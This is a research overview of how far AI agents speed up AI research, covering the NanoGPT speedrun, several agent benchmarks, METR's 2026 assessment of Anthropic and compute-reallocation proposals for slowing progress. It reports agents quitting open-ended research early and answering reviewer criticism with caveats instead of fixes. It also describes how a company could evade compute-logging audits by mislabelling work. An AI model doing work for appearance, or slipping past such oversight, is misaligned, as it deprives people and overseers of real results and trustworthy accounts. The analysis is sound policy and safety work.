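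METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight H100s. Contestants cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes by April 2026.

To estimate what this progress costs in human labour, METR interviewed two leading contestants about six of their records. The two contestants had spent about 142 hours on improvements that added up to 9.8 percent, or about 14 hours per 1 percent. METR also used an AI judge to estimate the hours behind every record from its code. After correcting for the judge's tendency to underestimate, METR arrived at about 16 hours per 1 percent. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500. METR left out compute spending because it was small. One contestant paid about $3,000 for compute across 18 records, or less than $170 each, while the labour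 behind an average record in the interviews was worth roughly $3,500.

METR counted both tokens and chip time as costs for the agents. In each run, an agent could spend up to $10,000 over five days, had 32 H100s for experiments, and started from a record of 85.56 seconds. Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, made no real progress. Their apparent gains were timing noise and disappeared when METR reran the programs. Claude Opus 4.8 cut the time by about 1.5 percent and GPT-5.5 by about 1 percent. Their horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human progress.

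| Human labour for a 1 percent improvement | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Experiments accounted for 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs. METR thinks the agents used their chips inefficiently because they always had 32 available, so this high share may not mean they were short of compute. It also doubts that cheaper experiments would have changed the horizons or the largest speedups much. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants of its solution, mostly by adjusting the same few settings. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60 percent of Opus 4.8's gain and half of GPT-5.5's. Better ideas would probably have helped these agents more than extra chips.

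The horizon combines tokens and chips in one budget, so it can't measure how well one replaces the other. It also leaves out people working with agents, who may do better than people or agents alone.

Tests in the speedrun are unusually cheap. One attempt takes about a minute and a half on eight chips and costs about 40 cents at $2 per chip-hour, so agents can afford hundreds of poor attempts. METR notes that developers at a leading company may not know whether a change to pre-training works until they have spent millions of dollars on compute. Small contests can still produce methods that are useful at larger scales. Muon, a procedure for adjusting a model's parameters during training, came from the speedrun and is now widely used.

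### Research without an automatic score

The speedrun agents learned within minutes whether a change had helped, but many research questions don't come with a score. Peter Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on two such questions and describe the results in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*.

The team found two unpublished AI papers whose authors agreed to write down the papers' main research questions. Agents then had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of API credit and compute to answer those questions. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

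Both agents spent less than half of their API budget and stopped hours before the deadline, even though they could monitor their spending and were encouraged to use the whole budget. They proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, then dropped them after tests on poor or synthetic data. Within the first day they had given up their most ambitious aims, and neither changed its approach much afterwards. The agents consulted AI reviewers, which pointed out many of the weaknesses that the human reviewers later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats to their papers instead of trying something else.

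In these two cases, the agents' judgement limited their research, and a larger budget would probably have changed little. But two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that agents had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Some of the team are also well-known sceptics of explosive AI progress, though they acknowledge this and recruited collaborators who disagreed with them. Agents with better judgement might use up their budgets and need more compute, so the result doesn't show what will limit later agents.

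### Adding agents and chips together

In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), most of them at Meta, tested a system in which agents run experiments without waiting for one another's to finish. Each agent has its own H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. A central program stores solutions and their scores, and gives each agent, whenever it is free, one solution to improve or two to combine. The researchers ran the system on 30 competitions from Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests, and converted each result into a percentile among the entrants.

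| Set-up | After 3 hours | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 agent with 1 chip | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| 4 agents with 4 chips | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| 8 agents with 8 chips | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| 8 agents, no shared solutions | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |
| 8 agents that score their own work | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |

Going from one agent to four raised the score by 13 to 16 points, but going from four to eight made almost no difference after the first few hours. The standard errors are about 3.5 points.

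The extra chips raised the score as well as saving time. With 144 chip-hours in total, eight agents scored 7.5 points higher than one, probably because they explored a wider range of solutions. This advantage depended on sharing, since eight agents that always started from scratch levelled off at about the score a single agent eventually reached.

Reliable scoring mattered as much as chips. In the first four set-ups, a separate program scored every solution on data whose answers the agents couldn't see. When agents scored their own work, bugs and lucky choices of test data misled the search, and agents with eight chips did no better than agents with one chip and reliable scoring. Leading developers often lack reliable scores, so extra chips may help them less than in these experiments. The models may also have seen winning Kaggle solutions in training, since many are public.

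Hambardzumyan and colleagues fitted a formula to these results. In it, the best number of agents grows with the square root of total chip-hours. For 100 chip-hours, it gives about seven agents working for 14 hours. For 10,000, it gives about 74 agents working for 135 hours, but the researchers didn't test more than eight agents.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with up to 100 agents in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, close to the test that Trammell proposed for limits on coordination. They gave a small open model 12 tasks that a program can score, such as speeding up GPU code or writing a computer-checkable mathematical proof. Each agent worked for 12 hours. When agents worked alone and only the best result counted, the first 20 achieved 60 to 94 percent of the gain from about 100.

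Agents that shared notes as a team did better, but only up to a certain team size. On all four tasks where the researchers tried very large teams, a team of 100 did worse than a team of 64. Ten separate teams of ten beat the team of 100 on all four of these tasks, and beat 100 lone agents on 10 of the 12 tasks. Members of a team can build on each other's discoveries, and running several teams gives several independent chances of a good result.

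The evidence on how to organise teams of agents is mixed. In tests by Wang and colleagues, teams did worse when a manager agent assigned the work. But *AReaL-RSI* (2026) reports that agents with specialised roles and shared results cut the running time of GPU code by 1.9 to 27.5 percent compared with independent agents, and by 1.3 to 33.9 percent compared with agents that only shared results.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues gave each additional agent its own chip. Wang and colleagues gave each agent its own sandbox, so the capacity to run experiments probably also grew with the number of agents. Neither study can show how much a large group of agents would achieve with a fixed number of chips.

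### Changing only the chips or only the researcher

*AutoScientists* (2026) reports a test that added GPUs while keeping the agents the same. On a small language model, each experiment ran 1.52 times faster from start to finish with two GPUs than with one, and 2.18 times faster with four. The extra GPUs did not shorten the time the agents spent thinking. If training time fell in proportion to the number of GPUs, thinking took about 30 percent of the total time with one GPU, and adding GPUs could never make the whole process much more than three times faster.

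In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) varied the researcher while keeping the chips fixed. In each of eight tasks, the model under test proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a second agent, the same one in every run, writes the code. Each run can use one H100 for up to 40 hours, with no limit on the tokens the model can write within 120 hours. They also hired 24 human experts to attempt the tasks with the same coding agent, and used the best human attempt at each task as the baseline.

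The main measure is the compute multiplier, which is the chip time the best expert needs to reach a given score divided by the chip time the model needs. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it needed less than half as much chip time as the expert. GPT-4's multiplier was 0.03. Since December 2025, the multiplier of leading models has doubled about every three months. These results support Davidson's argument that smarter agents can raise the limit on research speed by learning more from the same chips.

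A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. On the four tasks where Jaffe and Sherburn plot results against cost, Opus 5.5 consistently outperformed people for less money, so it had no expenditure horizon within the budgets they tested. Opus 4.8, which had the longest horizon on NanoGPT in July, had a multiplier of only 0.84. The July results therefore probably understate what current models can do.

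Opus 5.5 was much faster than the experts, but its final results exceeded the best expert's by only about 14 percent. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' final submissions and found none with a component new to the literature. Their tasks also come with a fast and reliable score. When they withheld the score on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although four tasks are too few to be sure of the effect.

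They also tested whether one model, Opus 5.0, could make up for limited experiments by thinking more. They kept it thinking during each experiment until it had written 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. It became 1.38 times as efficient with its chip time, but the confidence interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain. In these runs, the model often predicted results and set conditions for stopping an experiment early.

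If the 1.38 is right, the extra thinking had the same effect as about 15 more chip-hours, which would have cost $38 at the study's price of $2.50 an hour. But the thinking raised the total cost of a run by 53 percent, or roughly $140, so renting the chip for longer would have been cheaper. If the experiments had needed 1,000 chips instead of one and the thinking had saved the same share of chip time, $140 of thinking would have saved $38,000 in chip rental. Extra thinking should therefore save the most money when experiments need many chips, if it works equally well in those experiments, which this study didn't test.

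Jaffe and Sherburn also added their trend to the model by Cunningham and colleagues, which had left out improvements in the choice of experiments. Each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index then has the same effect as about 16 percent more experiment compute. The research loop would sustain itself for most values of γ that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible, where γ is the importance of agents' ability relative to their quantity. Jaffe and Sherburn call the calculation a naive extrapolation, and it assumes that AI directs every experiment and that no research money goes to people.

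### Chip time that agents waste

Agents can also free up compute by wasting less of it. *ComputeWise* (Pakhomov, Pakhomova and colleagues, 2026) gave agents simulated chips that replay the timing and results of real training runs. Across eight models, 52 percent of chip time went to experiments needed for the answer, 22 percent went to unnecessary experiments, and 26 percent was idle.

In one task, Claude Opus 5.5 had to choose among nine optimizers, which are procedures for adjusting a model's parameters. Within half an hour of training, it was clear that eight of them couldn't meet the requirements, so a careful engineer with four chips would have finished in 4 hours. Opus tested all nine in full and took 19 hours. Its answer was right, and the chips were busy 93 percent of the time. The tokens cost about $2 and the chips about $520.

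Telling agents to hurry or to keep every chip busy didn't solve the problem. Pakhomov and colleagues then had the agents write a plan first, and used ordinary code to start the jobs and cancel any that early results had made unnecessary. This removed more than 80 percent of the extra time. For four of the five models tested, a run cost less than $15 in tokens and saved up to 57 chip-hours.

A little planning substituted for compute here, but even eliminating all the waste would only roughly double the number of useful experiments. The researchers also chose their nine tasks because agents kept wasting time on them, so waste in ordinary research may be lower. *Athanor* (2026) reports that in a four-day project to improve a model after its main training run, chips sat idle waiting for an agent for less than 1 percent of chip-hours.

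### What the tests cost

The project in *Athanor* used 3,086 chip-hours and cost about $11,800, and the agents' inference made up 9 percent of that cost. The split is very different in other tests. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) gives costs for MLE-bench (75 Kaggle competitions) and PaperBench (in which agents reproduce 20 published papers).

| Test | Total cost | Share spent on chips for experiments |
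|---|---|---|
| Choice of optimizer, one run, Pakhomov and colleagues | $522 | more than 99 percent |
| Four-day project, *Athanor* | $11,800 | 91 percent |
| NanoGPT, one run, METR | up to $10,000 | 70 to 90 percent |
| MLE-bench, all tasks once | $5,500 | about 50 percent |
| Opus 5.5, one run, Jaffe and Sherburn | $282 | at most 35 percent |
| PaperBench, all tasks once | $9,500 | about 4 percent |

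The share spent on experiments depends largely on how much computation they need. An agent uses few tokens while a training run takes hours, but it uses many when most of the work is reading papers and writing code. All of these figures except the optimizer test's come from real chips, and most are based on list prices for the agents' tokens. A company that runs its own models would pay less for tokens, so experiments would make up a larger share of its costs.

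Agents' results vary from one attempt to the next, so reliable measurements need many repeated runs. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares agents under standard conditions, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks. Repeating everything eight times would cost about $320,000. Researchers can shrink tests that consist of simple questions by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank models in nearly the same order. According to Hugging Face, they can shrink agent tests only by a factor of 2 to 3.5, and tests that involve training models hardly at all.

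In research too, evaluation can take more compute than training. To test one new model design on The Well, a collection of physics simulations, researchers have to train it 80 times, for 12 hours each time. A company whose agents propose many designs would have to repeat this kind of testing many times.

### A direct test of substitution

Cunningham and colleagues propose giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute, and suggest using agents instead of people to keep the cost down. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, twice as much compute, or both. But it would be hard to estimate σ from their answers, because the predicted gain from doubling labour is almost the same whether σ is 0.7 or 1, and managers can't guess precisely enough to distinguish the two.

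Agents allow much larger changes in the amount of labour. With equal weights on labour and compute, a group with a thousand times as much labour and the same chips would be about seven times faster if σ were 1 than if it were 0.7. That difference should be visible even with wide margins of error. A second group with a thousand times as much of both labour and chips would help show how much of any shortfall came from agents duplicating each other's work.

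In Jaffe and Sherburn's tests, a run with Opus 5.5 used about $180 of tokens and $100 of chip time. Running both versions of the experiment six times on each of their eight tasks would cost about $22 million at list prices, which is less than Anthropic spent on R&D compute on an average day in the first half of 2026. The tasks are small and easy to score, so a company would also have to repeat the test on problems that need larger experiments.

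## Anthropic's faster progress in 2026 and the dispute over its cause

Without such an experiment, the best evidence on how much AI speeds up research at a leading company is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. METR's staff worked with the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI caused most of the acceleration. Anthropic's compute also grew during this period, and critics disagree with METR about how much of the acceleration that growth caused.

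### Two years of progress in one

METR studied benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, code output and spending on agents' inference. It also interviewed about 15 key staff. According to thezvi, who quotes the assessment at length, Anthropic withheld a few items that it considered too sensitive. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it free tokens and access to their models, as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes.

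The main public measure of this progress is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). The data include three unreleased models that finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the unreleased models account for the difference.

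METR's overall judgement is less precise than the interval suggests. It thinks Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks is around twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes several challenges to the estimate. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that jump, he finds progress was only about 1.4 times as fast. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that the scores were just the part of METR's evidence that Anthropic left unredacted, not the main evidence. Outsiders can't check this without seeing the redacted evidence.

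Anthropic's acceleration also looks smaller when its models are compared with those of other companies. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or that it tuned its models less to the tests than its rivals did. Karthik Tadepalli, the economist who modelled the loop's returns to efficiency, expected to cast doubt on METR's result but was convinced after checking it against public data.

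METR says its estimate could be too high because the index mostly covers tasks that are easy to grade, and because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast. It says the estimate could also be too low, because some growth rates have risen again recently and the index has sometimes understated how much more useful new models were in practice.

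### The share METR credits to AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Its best guess is that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Rodriguez says hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but couldn't have sustained it for so long. The timing also fits AI being the cause, because progress sped up around when Claude became able to write code on its own for hours.

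Staff told METR that AI was helping mainly as an assistant, although there were signs that agents would soon contribute more on their own.

METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It considered limits on algorithms, training compute, experiment compute and data. But its understanding of these limits changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it says it isn't confident in its current view.

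Even if METR is right, its finding applies to a company that keeps adding chips. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts the growth of Anthropic's compute spending at fourfold a year and OpenAI's at threefold. A company can avoid a shortage of experiment compute for a year by buying more, so its progress in that year is little evidence of how fast it could go with a fixed amount.

Anthropic redacted the reasoning behind the 80 percent and the analysis of bottlenecks from the roughly 100-page report METR submitted, so outsiders can't examine either. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that revealing what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. METR says that much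 of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so full publication might not settle the question.

### How much more productive researchers have become

Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model said in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers, and because one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey in May for its sample size, question wording and framing.

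Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, tried to infer AI uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies researchers' output, from what they produce. His note gives his own view, and he says others at METR disagree. He started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, AI helps with nothing else, and a researcher's output is proportional to code^0.5 × other work^0.5, then eight times as much code makes a researcher 2.8 times as productive.

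This uplift would be almost the same, at 2.75, if code and other work were harder to substitute for each other, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. Researchers would then respond to faster coding by moving time from coding to the rest of their research, so they could produce eight times as much code only if AI made each hour of coding about 23 times as productive.

The quality of the new code matters more. AI may write longer programs for the same task, and researchers may use it to write code they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand. In an earlier METR trial, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI. Kwa corrects for this and assumes that AI helps less with the most important code, which gives an uplift between 1.8 and 2.1. His central estimate is 2.5.

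To get from researchers to research, Kwa uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt, co-author of the SlowCorp thought experiment:

speed of research = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

An uplift of 2.83 with no extra compute would make research 1.77 times as fast. Doubling its speed would take an uplift of 3.52. If staff really were 12 times as productive, research would be 3.9 times as fast, well above METR's range. Either the self-reports are too high or this model overstates how much labour contributes to research speed.

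### Cotra's higher estimate

Ajeya Cotra argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that an uplift of about 10 is plausible. She works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Cotra first separates the contribution of software from that of training compute. If each accounted for half of the earlier progress and training compute kept its old pace, software would have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. If software accounted for two thirds, it would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. She uses a range of 2 to 3, partly because the size of the overall acceleration is uncertain.

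She then gives labour and experiment compute equal weight, so the uplift has to be the square of the gain in software progress, or 4 to 9. Finally, faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. She thinks it may have reached about 10 after several months of this, close to what staff report, but stresses that this estimate is very uncertain. By an uplift of 10 she means that researchers experience ten days for every day that passes outside, not that there are ten times as many staff.

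Her calculation assumes that Anthropic didn't scale its experiment compute faster than before. If it did, much less uplift would explain the same progress.

### Tadepalli's reply

In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that experiment compute, which he calls R&D compute, caused much of Anthropic's faster progress. METR's public findings rule out training compute as the cause, but not experiment compute.

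His argument uses Greenblatt's model. If AI doubles researchers' productivity, they have more ideas ready to test, so an extra chip-hour of experiments is worth 2^0.55, or about 1.46, times as much as before. If a chip-hour still costs the same, the company gains by adding experiment compute until that has doubled too. In general, a company whose researchers become K times as productive should use K times as much experiment compute. Its research then goes K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K times as fast.

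The table shows how much uplift a company needs for a given gain in speed. In the middle column, experiment compute stays on the path it would have followed anyway.

| Speed of software progress, relative to before | Uplift needed with no extra experiment compute | Uplift needed if experiment compute rises in step |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.5 | 2 |
| 2.5 times | 5.3 | 2.5 |
| 3 times | 7.4 | 3 |

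On a logarithmic scale, the exponents divide the credit 55 to 45 between AI and experiment compute. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, applies this split to METR's 80 percent and attributes 44 percent of the acceleration to AI and 36 percent to experiment compute. Other causes account for the remaining 20 percent.

Applied to METR's figure of 1.9, these shares mean that AI made progress 1.33 times as fast, experiment compute multiplied that by 1.26, and other causes multiplied it by a further 1.14. If Anthropic had kept its experiment compute on the earlier path, its progress would have been about 1.5 times as fast instead of 1.9. The uplift behind these numbers is only 1.67, which is below Kwa's range and far below what staff report.

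Some of METR's interviews support the idea that compute and AI together sped up progress. One researcher said people could "spam 10 ideas" at Claude and see which ones worked. Another said AI let the team try many more experiments at the same time. A third said they were limited only by ideas and compute, and no longer by code. If agents produce more ideas worth testing, a company has good reason to provide more chips to test them.

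METR and Tadepalli may also be answering different questions. Without better AI, Anthropic would have had less reason to expand its experiments, so METR could reasonably have credited AI with the benefits of that expansion. Tadepalli considers this the most charitable reading of the 80 percent figure. His split is the one needed to estimate what would happen if the company had the agents but not the extra chips.

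### Rising costs and slow decisions

Tadepalli's calculation assumes that each additional chip-hour costs the same as the last. He thinks this is probably false, because Anthropic has to buy the chips in a tight market or take them from training and customers. If costs rise steeply, the company adds less compute and AI deserves more of the credit. Greenblatt's model gives these results for a doubling of researchers' productivity:

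| Rise in the cost of another chip-hour when experiment compute doubles | Increase in experiment compute | AI's share of the combined effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 percent | 55 percent |
| 1.5 times | 40 percent | 72 percent |
| 2 times | 28 percent | 78 percent |
| 2.5 times | 23 percent | 81 percent |
| 4 times | 16 percent | 85 percent |

According to Barlark, Tadepalli says that AI's share reaches 80 percent only if the cost rises about 2.5-fold with each doubling. This figure agrees with the table. These are shares of what AI and experiment compute achieved together. If other causes account for 20 percent of the total acceleration, AI can account for 80 percent only if extra experiment compute contributed nothing.

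Rents for H100s rose 60 percent in a year when Anthropic's research and development spending grew about fivefold. That rent increase is much smaller than 2.5-fold per doubling. But the revenue Anthropic gives up by taking chips from customers could rise faster than rents.

If labour and compute are hard to substitute for each other, AI's share falls, because a shortage of experiments does more harm when researchers are more productive, which gives the company a stronger reason to add chips. Tadepalli finds that the share then stays below 75 percent even if the cost quadruples with each doubling.

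Perhaps Anthropic couldn't move its compute quickly enough. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share could reach 80 percent only if the company had made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year. He doubts it was that slow, since he expects leading developers to reconsider their compute allocation every month.

A higher weight on labour would also support METR's case. Tadepalli considers a weight of 0.9 implausible because leading companies spend more on R&D compute than on staff. If companies spend on each input in proportion to what it contributes, labour's weight should be below 0.55. That inference is weak because companies can't hire as many top researchers as they want at the going wage, so labour may contribute more than its share of the budget suggests.

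The survey of OpenAI's research organisation gives another rough estimate. The median answers imply that losing 40 percent of a team's headcount would slow research as much as losing 30 percent of its compute, which would give labour a weight of about 0.41 and compute 0.59. AI would then account for only 33 of METR's 80 percentage points. But the two medians may come from different people.

### Whether Anthropic's research compute grew faster

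Tadepalli infers the increase in experiment compute from what a sensible company would do. Anthropic's share filing provides a partial check, since it shows that the company's spending on training, research and internal use of Claude rose about 4.9-fold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026.

Anthropic's compute was already growing before October 2025, so it could explain an acceleration only by rising above its earlier trend, which the filing doesn't establish. Kwa puts the growth of compute at threefold a year. If Anthropic's experiment compute used to grow at that rate and then grew 4.9-fold, it ended the year at 1.65 times the trend level, which would have made research 1.25 times as fast, almost exactly the contribution in Tadepalli's split. If the earlier trend was fourfold a year, the extra compute would have made research only 1.10 times as fast and would account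 for about 15 percent of the acceleration instead of 36 percent.

The spending figures are a poor substitute for data on experiments because they include final training runs and agents' inference, they stop in June, and a dollar bought fewer chip-hours as rents rose. But they suggest that METR's finding about training compute does not cover most of the budget. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said on 4 December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. At the earlier price of $2.2 million for 10²⁴ FLOP, such a run costs at most about $220 million, or less than 4 percent of what Anthropic spent on training, research and internal use in six months.

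METR's data included training compute in many areas and agents' inference spending over time. Anthropic could settle much of the dispute by publishing how its experiment compute grew before and after October 2025.

### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic has promised to take extra precautions once AI dramatically speeds up its research. According to Cotra, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities, called the Responsible Scaling Policy, set two conditions for this. Progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the increase must plausibly come from AI automating research rather than from compute or other inputs.

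In its August risk report, Anthropic said that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. Rodriguez reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private numbers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

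Anthropic first said in its share filing that it might soon reach the threshold. According to Rodriguez, the company said in a later version that it had crossed the threshold, based on both the current pace and what it expected from its next models. Tadepalli's split makes it less clear whether the second condition is met, since AI alone would have made progress only 1.33 times as fast. The condition may still be met, because Anthropic might not have added the extra compute without better AI.

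McCandlish said on 5 November that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He promised a report within weeks that would include Anthropic's own analysis of the pace of progress and its position under the policy.

### Slowing AI by moving compute

If experiment compute caused a large part of the acceleration, limiting it should slow AI progress. Tadepalli argues that his result strengthens the case for such limits. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies move compute from capabilities research (any work that makes models more capable) to other uses, such as serving customers. Dean also wrote the compute forecast for *AI 2027*.

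Their definition of capabilities research covers experiments on algorithms and data, producing training data, training more capable models, and running agents that help with any of these. It also includes work that improves both safety and capabilities. In their example, pacing cuts capabilities research from 66 percent of a company's compute to 20 percent, and customers then get 51 percent.

To make such a limit checkable, each company would log all the compute it uses. An entry for a research job would record the owner, the chips, the time, the code and data, and any agent that started it. The company would convert different chips into a common unit, use AI and human reviewers to sort the work, and estimate how many chips were idle. It might publish the totals every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects it had classed as unrelated to capabilities. An outside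 auditor would then check the figures.

Dean and Larsen accept that this basic version would fail against a company determined to cheat, which could run experiments on outside compute or mislabel capabilities research. They think further measures could keep the error to about 6 percent even under strong pressure to cheat.

The effect on progress depends on the disputed exponent for compute. Cutting capabilities compute from 66 to 20 percent leaves 30 percent of the original amount. If labour stays the same and the exponent is 0.45, software progress slows by 42 percent, which would undo most of Anthropic's acceleration. If the exponent is 0.1, the case Tadepalli rejects, progress slows by 11 percent. The real effect would be larger in both cases, because the limit also applies to agents' inference and to training.

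A limit on the share wouldn't slow progress for long if the company kept buying chips. If its total compute grew fourfold a year, 20 percent of the new total would exceed 66 percent of the original total after about ten months. Serving more customers could even speed up that growth by bringing in more revenue. The same amount of compute can also run more agents each year. Epoch AI estimates that capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold.

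Other proposals target the agents or training rather than experiments. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic has said it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, and it wants Congress to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days. In Greenblatt's model, even if each new AI model doubled researchers' productivity, going without it would slow research by about a third, and only during the wait. Tech Trenches objects that outsiders can't verify the wait and that Anthropic decides for itself which work counts as capabilities research. Dean and Larsen's logs would help outsiders verify the wait, but their auditors would still have to judge which work counts.

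OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a common limit on models' pre-training loss. Kaplan replied that reinforcement learning can make models much more capable without changing this loss. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss, while their AECI scores rose from 130 to 140. A limit on capabilities compute would cover pre-training, reinforcement learning, and the experiments behind both.
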